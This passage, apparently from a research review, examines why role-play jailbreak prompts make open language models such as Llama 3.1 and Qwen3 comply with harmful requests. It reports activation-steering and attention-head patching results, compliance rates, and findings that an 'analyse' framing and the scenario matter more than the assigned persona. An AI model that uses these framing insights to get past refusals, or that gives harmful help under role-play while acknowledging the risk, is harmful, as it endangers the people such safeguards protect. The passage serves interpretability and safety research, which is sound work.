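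Chowdhury and colleagues rightly describe these tests as exploratory. They built the repair and ablation directions from the same requests on which they measured the effect, then reported the most successful layer and strength. A repair strength of 1 would restore the average contrast to normal, but the best repairs used 1.5 to 3, which pushes it well past normal. A push that large could restore refusal even if the attack had never weakened it, as with the amplified refusal direction that Bosco and Srinivasan tested. The best ablations used strengths of 2 to 3. A strength of 2 turns a component of 10 into −10, so these ablations show the effect of reversing the contrast, which is a stronger change than removing it.

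### Undoing one part at a time

In the next, better-controlled tests, the researchers chose the layers and strengths using one set of requests, then measured the effects on 258 others. To undo the scenario internally without changing the prompt, for example, they took the average activation for harmful requests without the scenario, subtracted the average with it, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. The table shows the change in harmful compliance in percentage points, averaged over two role-play prompts and two layers.

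| Part undone | Parts in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Scenario, instructions | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Instructions | Scenario, instructions | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario | All three | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Instructions | All three | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona | All three | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

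Undoing the persona had almost no effect outside Gemma, but undoing the other parts had less effect when the prompt included a persona. In Llama, undoing the scenario cut harmful compliance by 54.5 points without a persona and by only 14.1 with one. The persona seems to act as a backup, so the prompt can still work after losing much of the scenario's internal effect. However, each edit covered a single layer and may have missed effects elsewhere.

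Many of these edits also made the models refuse benign requests. Undoing the scenario in prompts without a persona raised benign refusals by 33.5 points in Llama. In Gemma it caused the 87.4-point rise mentioned earlier, so the Gemma result is weak evidence of how role-play removes refusal of harmful requests in particular.

Two neighbouring layers in Llama gave very different results, which the average doesn't show. At layer 13, undoing the scenario cut harmful compliance by 91.1 points under the military prompt and 70.9 under the red-team prompt, but benign refusals rose by more than 65 points under both. At layer 12, harmful compliance fell by 31.0 and 24.8 points respectively, and benign refusals rose by no more than 1.2. The layer 12 edit was weaker but far more selective, so it is better evidence that the scenario changes something specific to harmful requests.

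### Three attention heads in Llama

Chowdhury and colleagues also copied the outputs of individual attention heads between two runs of the same AdvBench request in Llama 3.1 8B, using the red-team prompt. When they replaced the outputs of three heads in layer 15 with those from a prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) and refusals rose by 62.8 points.

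Replacing the output of all the heads in that layer had a smaller effect, 37.2 points, so some of the other heads probably work in the opposite direction. Refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points, which makes this edit much more selective than most of the steering. But the test could easily have missed damage to ordinary answers, because only 14.3% of the benign answers were useful before the edit and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

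Copying in the other direction was less effective. Putting the three heads' outputs from a prompt with the scenario into one without it raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points. The heads therefore carry an important part of the scenario's effect but can't reproduce all of it. The result also isn't a fresh test, because 230 of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced the choice of layers.

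The persona's effect was harder to find. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the output of a layer 15 block that processes each token separately with its output from a prompt without the persona, and refusals did not change. Copying in the other direction, from the complete prompt into one without a persona, lowered refusals by 12.4 points. This fits the idea of a backup, in which the scenario and the instructions can keep the attack going without the persona.

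The researchers changed the heads' outputs and observed the answers, but none of these experiments shows that the heads work by weakening the contrast at the assistant-start position.

### Complying while acknowledging the risk

Some role-playing models recognize harm in writing, so the evidence for recognition doesn't rest only on the score at the request position, which comes from activations and might not reflect recognition in any useful sense. Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that models under role-play can give harmful help even when their own reasoning acknowledges the safety risk. Qin and colleagues connect this to moral disengagement, a psychology term for the ways people suspend their moral standards while still knowing what they are.

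Like a high harmfulness reading, such an acknowledgement shows that role-play doesn't work only by hiding the harm, but it fits both accounts.

Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't seem to restore refusal. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 still gave harmful help on 91.1% of AdvBench requests and 87.9% of HarmBench requests under role-play. The contrast at the assistant-start position was already weak before the reasoning began. If refusal depends on that contrast, the model starts reasoning with only a weak signal to refuse, and a later remark about risk may come too late to make it refuse. We would need measurements during the reasoning to know whether the signal recovers.

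### How much the small persona effect shows

The text that assigns the character was the least important of the three parts, and prompts with only the scenario and instructions still got 65.8% harmful compliance. If a change of character were the main reason these prompts worked, that text should have mattered most. This is good evidence against that explanation, at least for these prompts.

A supporter of the persona-shift account could answer that the study used the wrong characters. Lu and colleagues found that professional roles such as consultant and reviewer are close to the default Assistant, and a threat analyst or a historian may be too. Switching from the Assistant to one of them would then be a small change, so the account would predict a small effect. This defence is reasonable, but the complete prompts succeeded 80.2% of the time, so if their characters are close to the Assistant,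 a model can be jailbroken without moving far from it. Nobody has measured where these four prompts put the models on the Assistant Axis.

The scenario may also imply a character without naming one. If someone must report on an attack, that suggests a person whose job is to write such reports, and the closing instructions ask for the sort of document that person would write. Some of the 65.8% might therefore come from an implied persona. Conversely, the persona part contains the assignment as well as the role, so some of its effect may come from giving the model a legitimate-sounding reason for the request, which the Assistant could accept without adopting another persona.

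A small test in Llama suggests that the scenario's effect depends more on the task than on the character. Using 32 requests, Chowdhury and colleagues changed only whether the scenario asked the model to explain how to carry out an activity or to analyse it. Llama refused every request when asked to explain, but gave harmful help with 53.1% to 81.2% of them when asked to analyse, depending on the wording. The implied professional is much the same in both versions, so changing the task description was enough to change whether the model refused. Copying head outputs between different wordings of the analysis task also changed the results, so the three heads don't simply distinguish requests for analysis from requests for instructions.

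Villains might produce a larger persona effect than professionals. Su and colleagues found that prompts matching an evil character worked far better on models already trained to have that character, so character can matter a lot when the model can fully adopt it. But an ordinary model may not be able to adopt a villain's character this way. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models' portrayals got steadily worse as the characters became less moral. The models had particular trouble with traits like deceitfulness and manipulativeness, which conflict with safety training.

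Villains are thus farther from the Assistant but harder for the model to portray. If the model portrays them poorly because safety training still influences it in character, a villain prompt may need to suppress refusal as well as assign the role. The model doesn't have this difficulty with professional characters, which may be one reason the four prompts worked so well even though the persona contributed so little.
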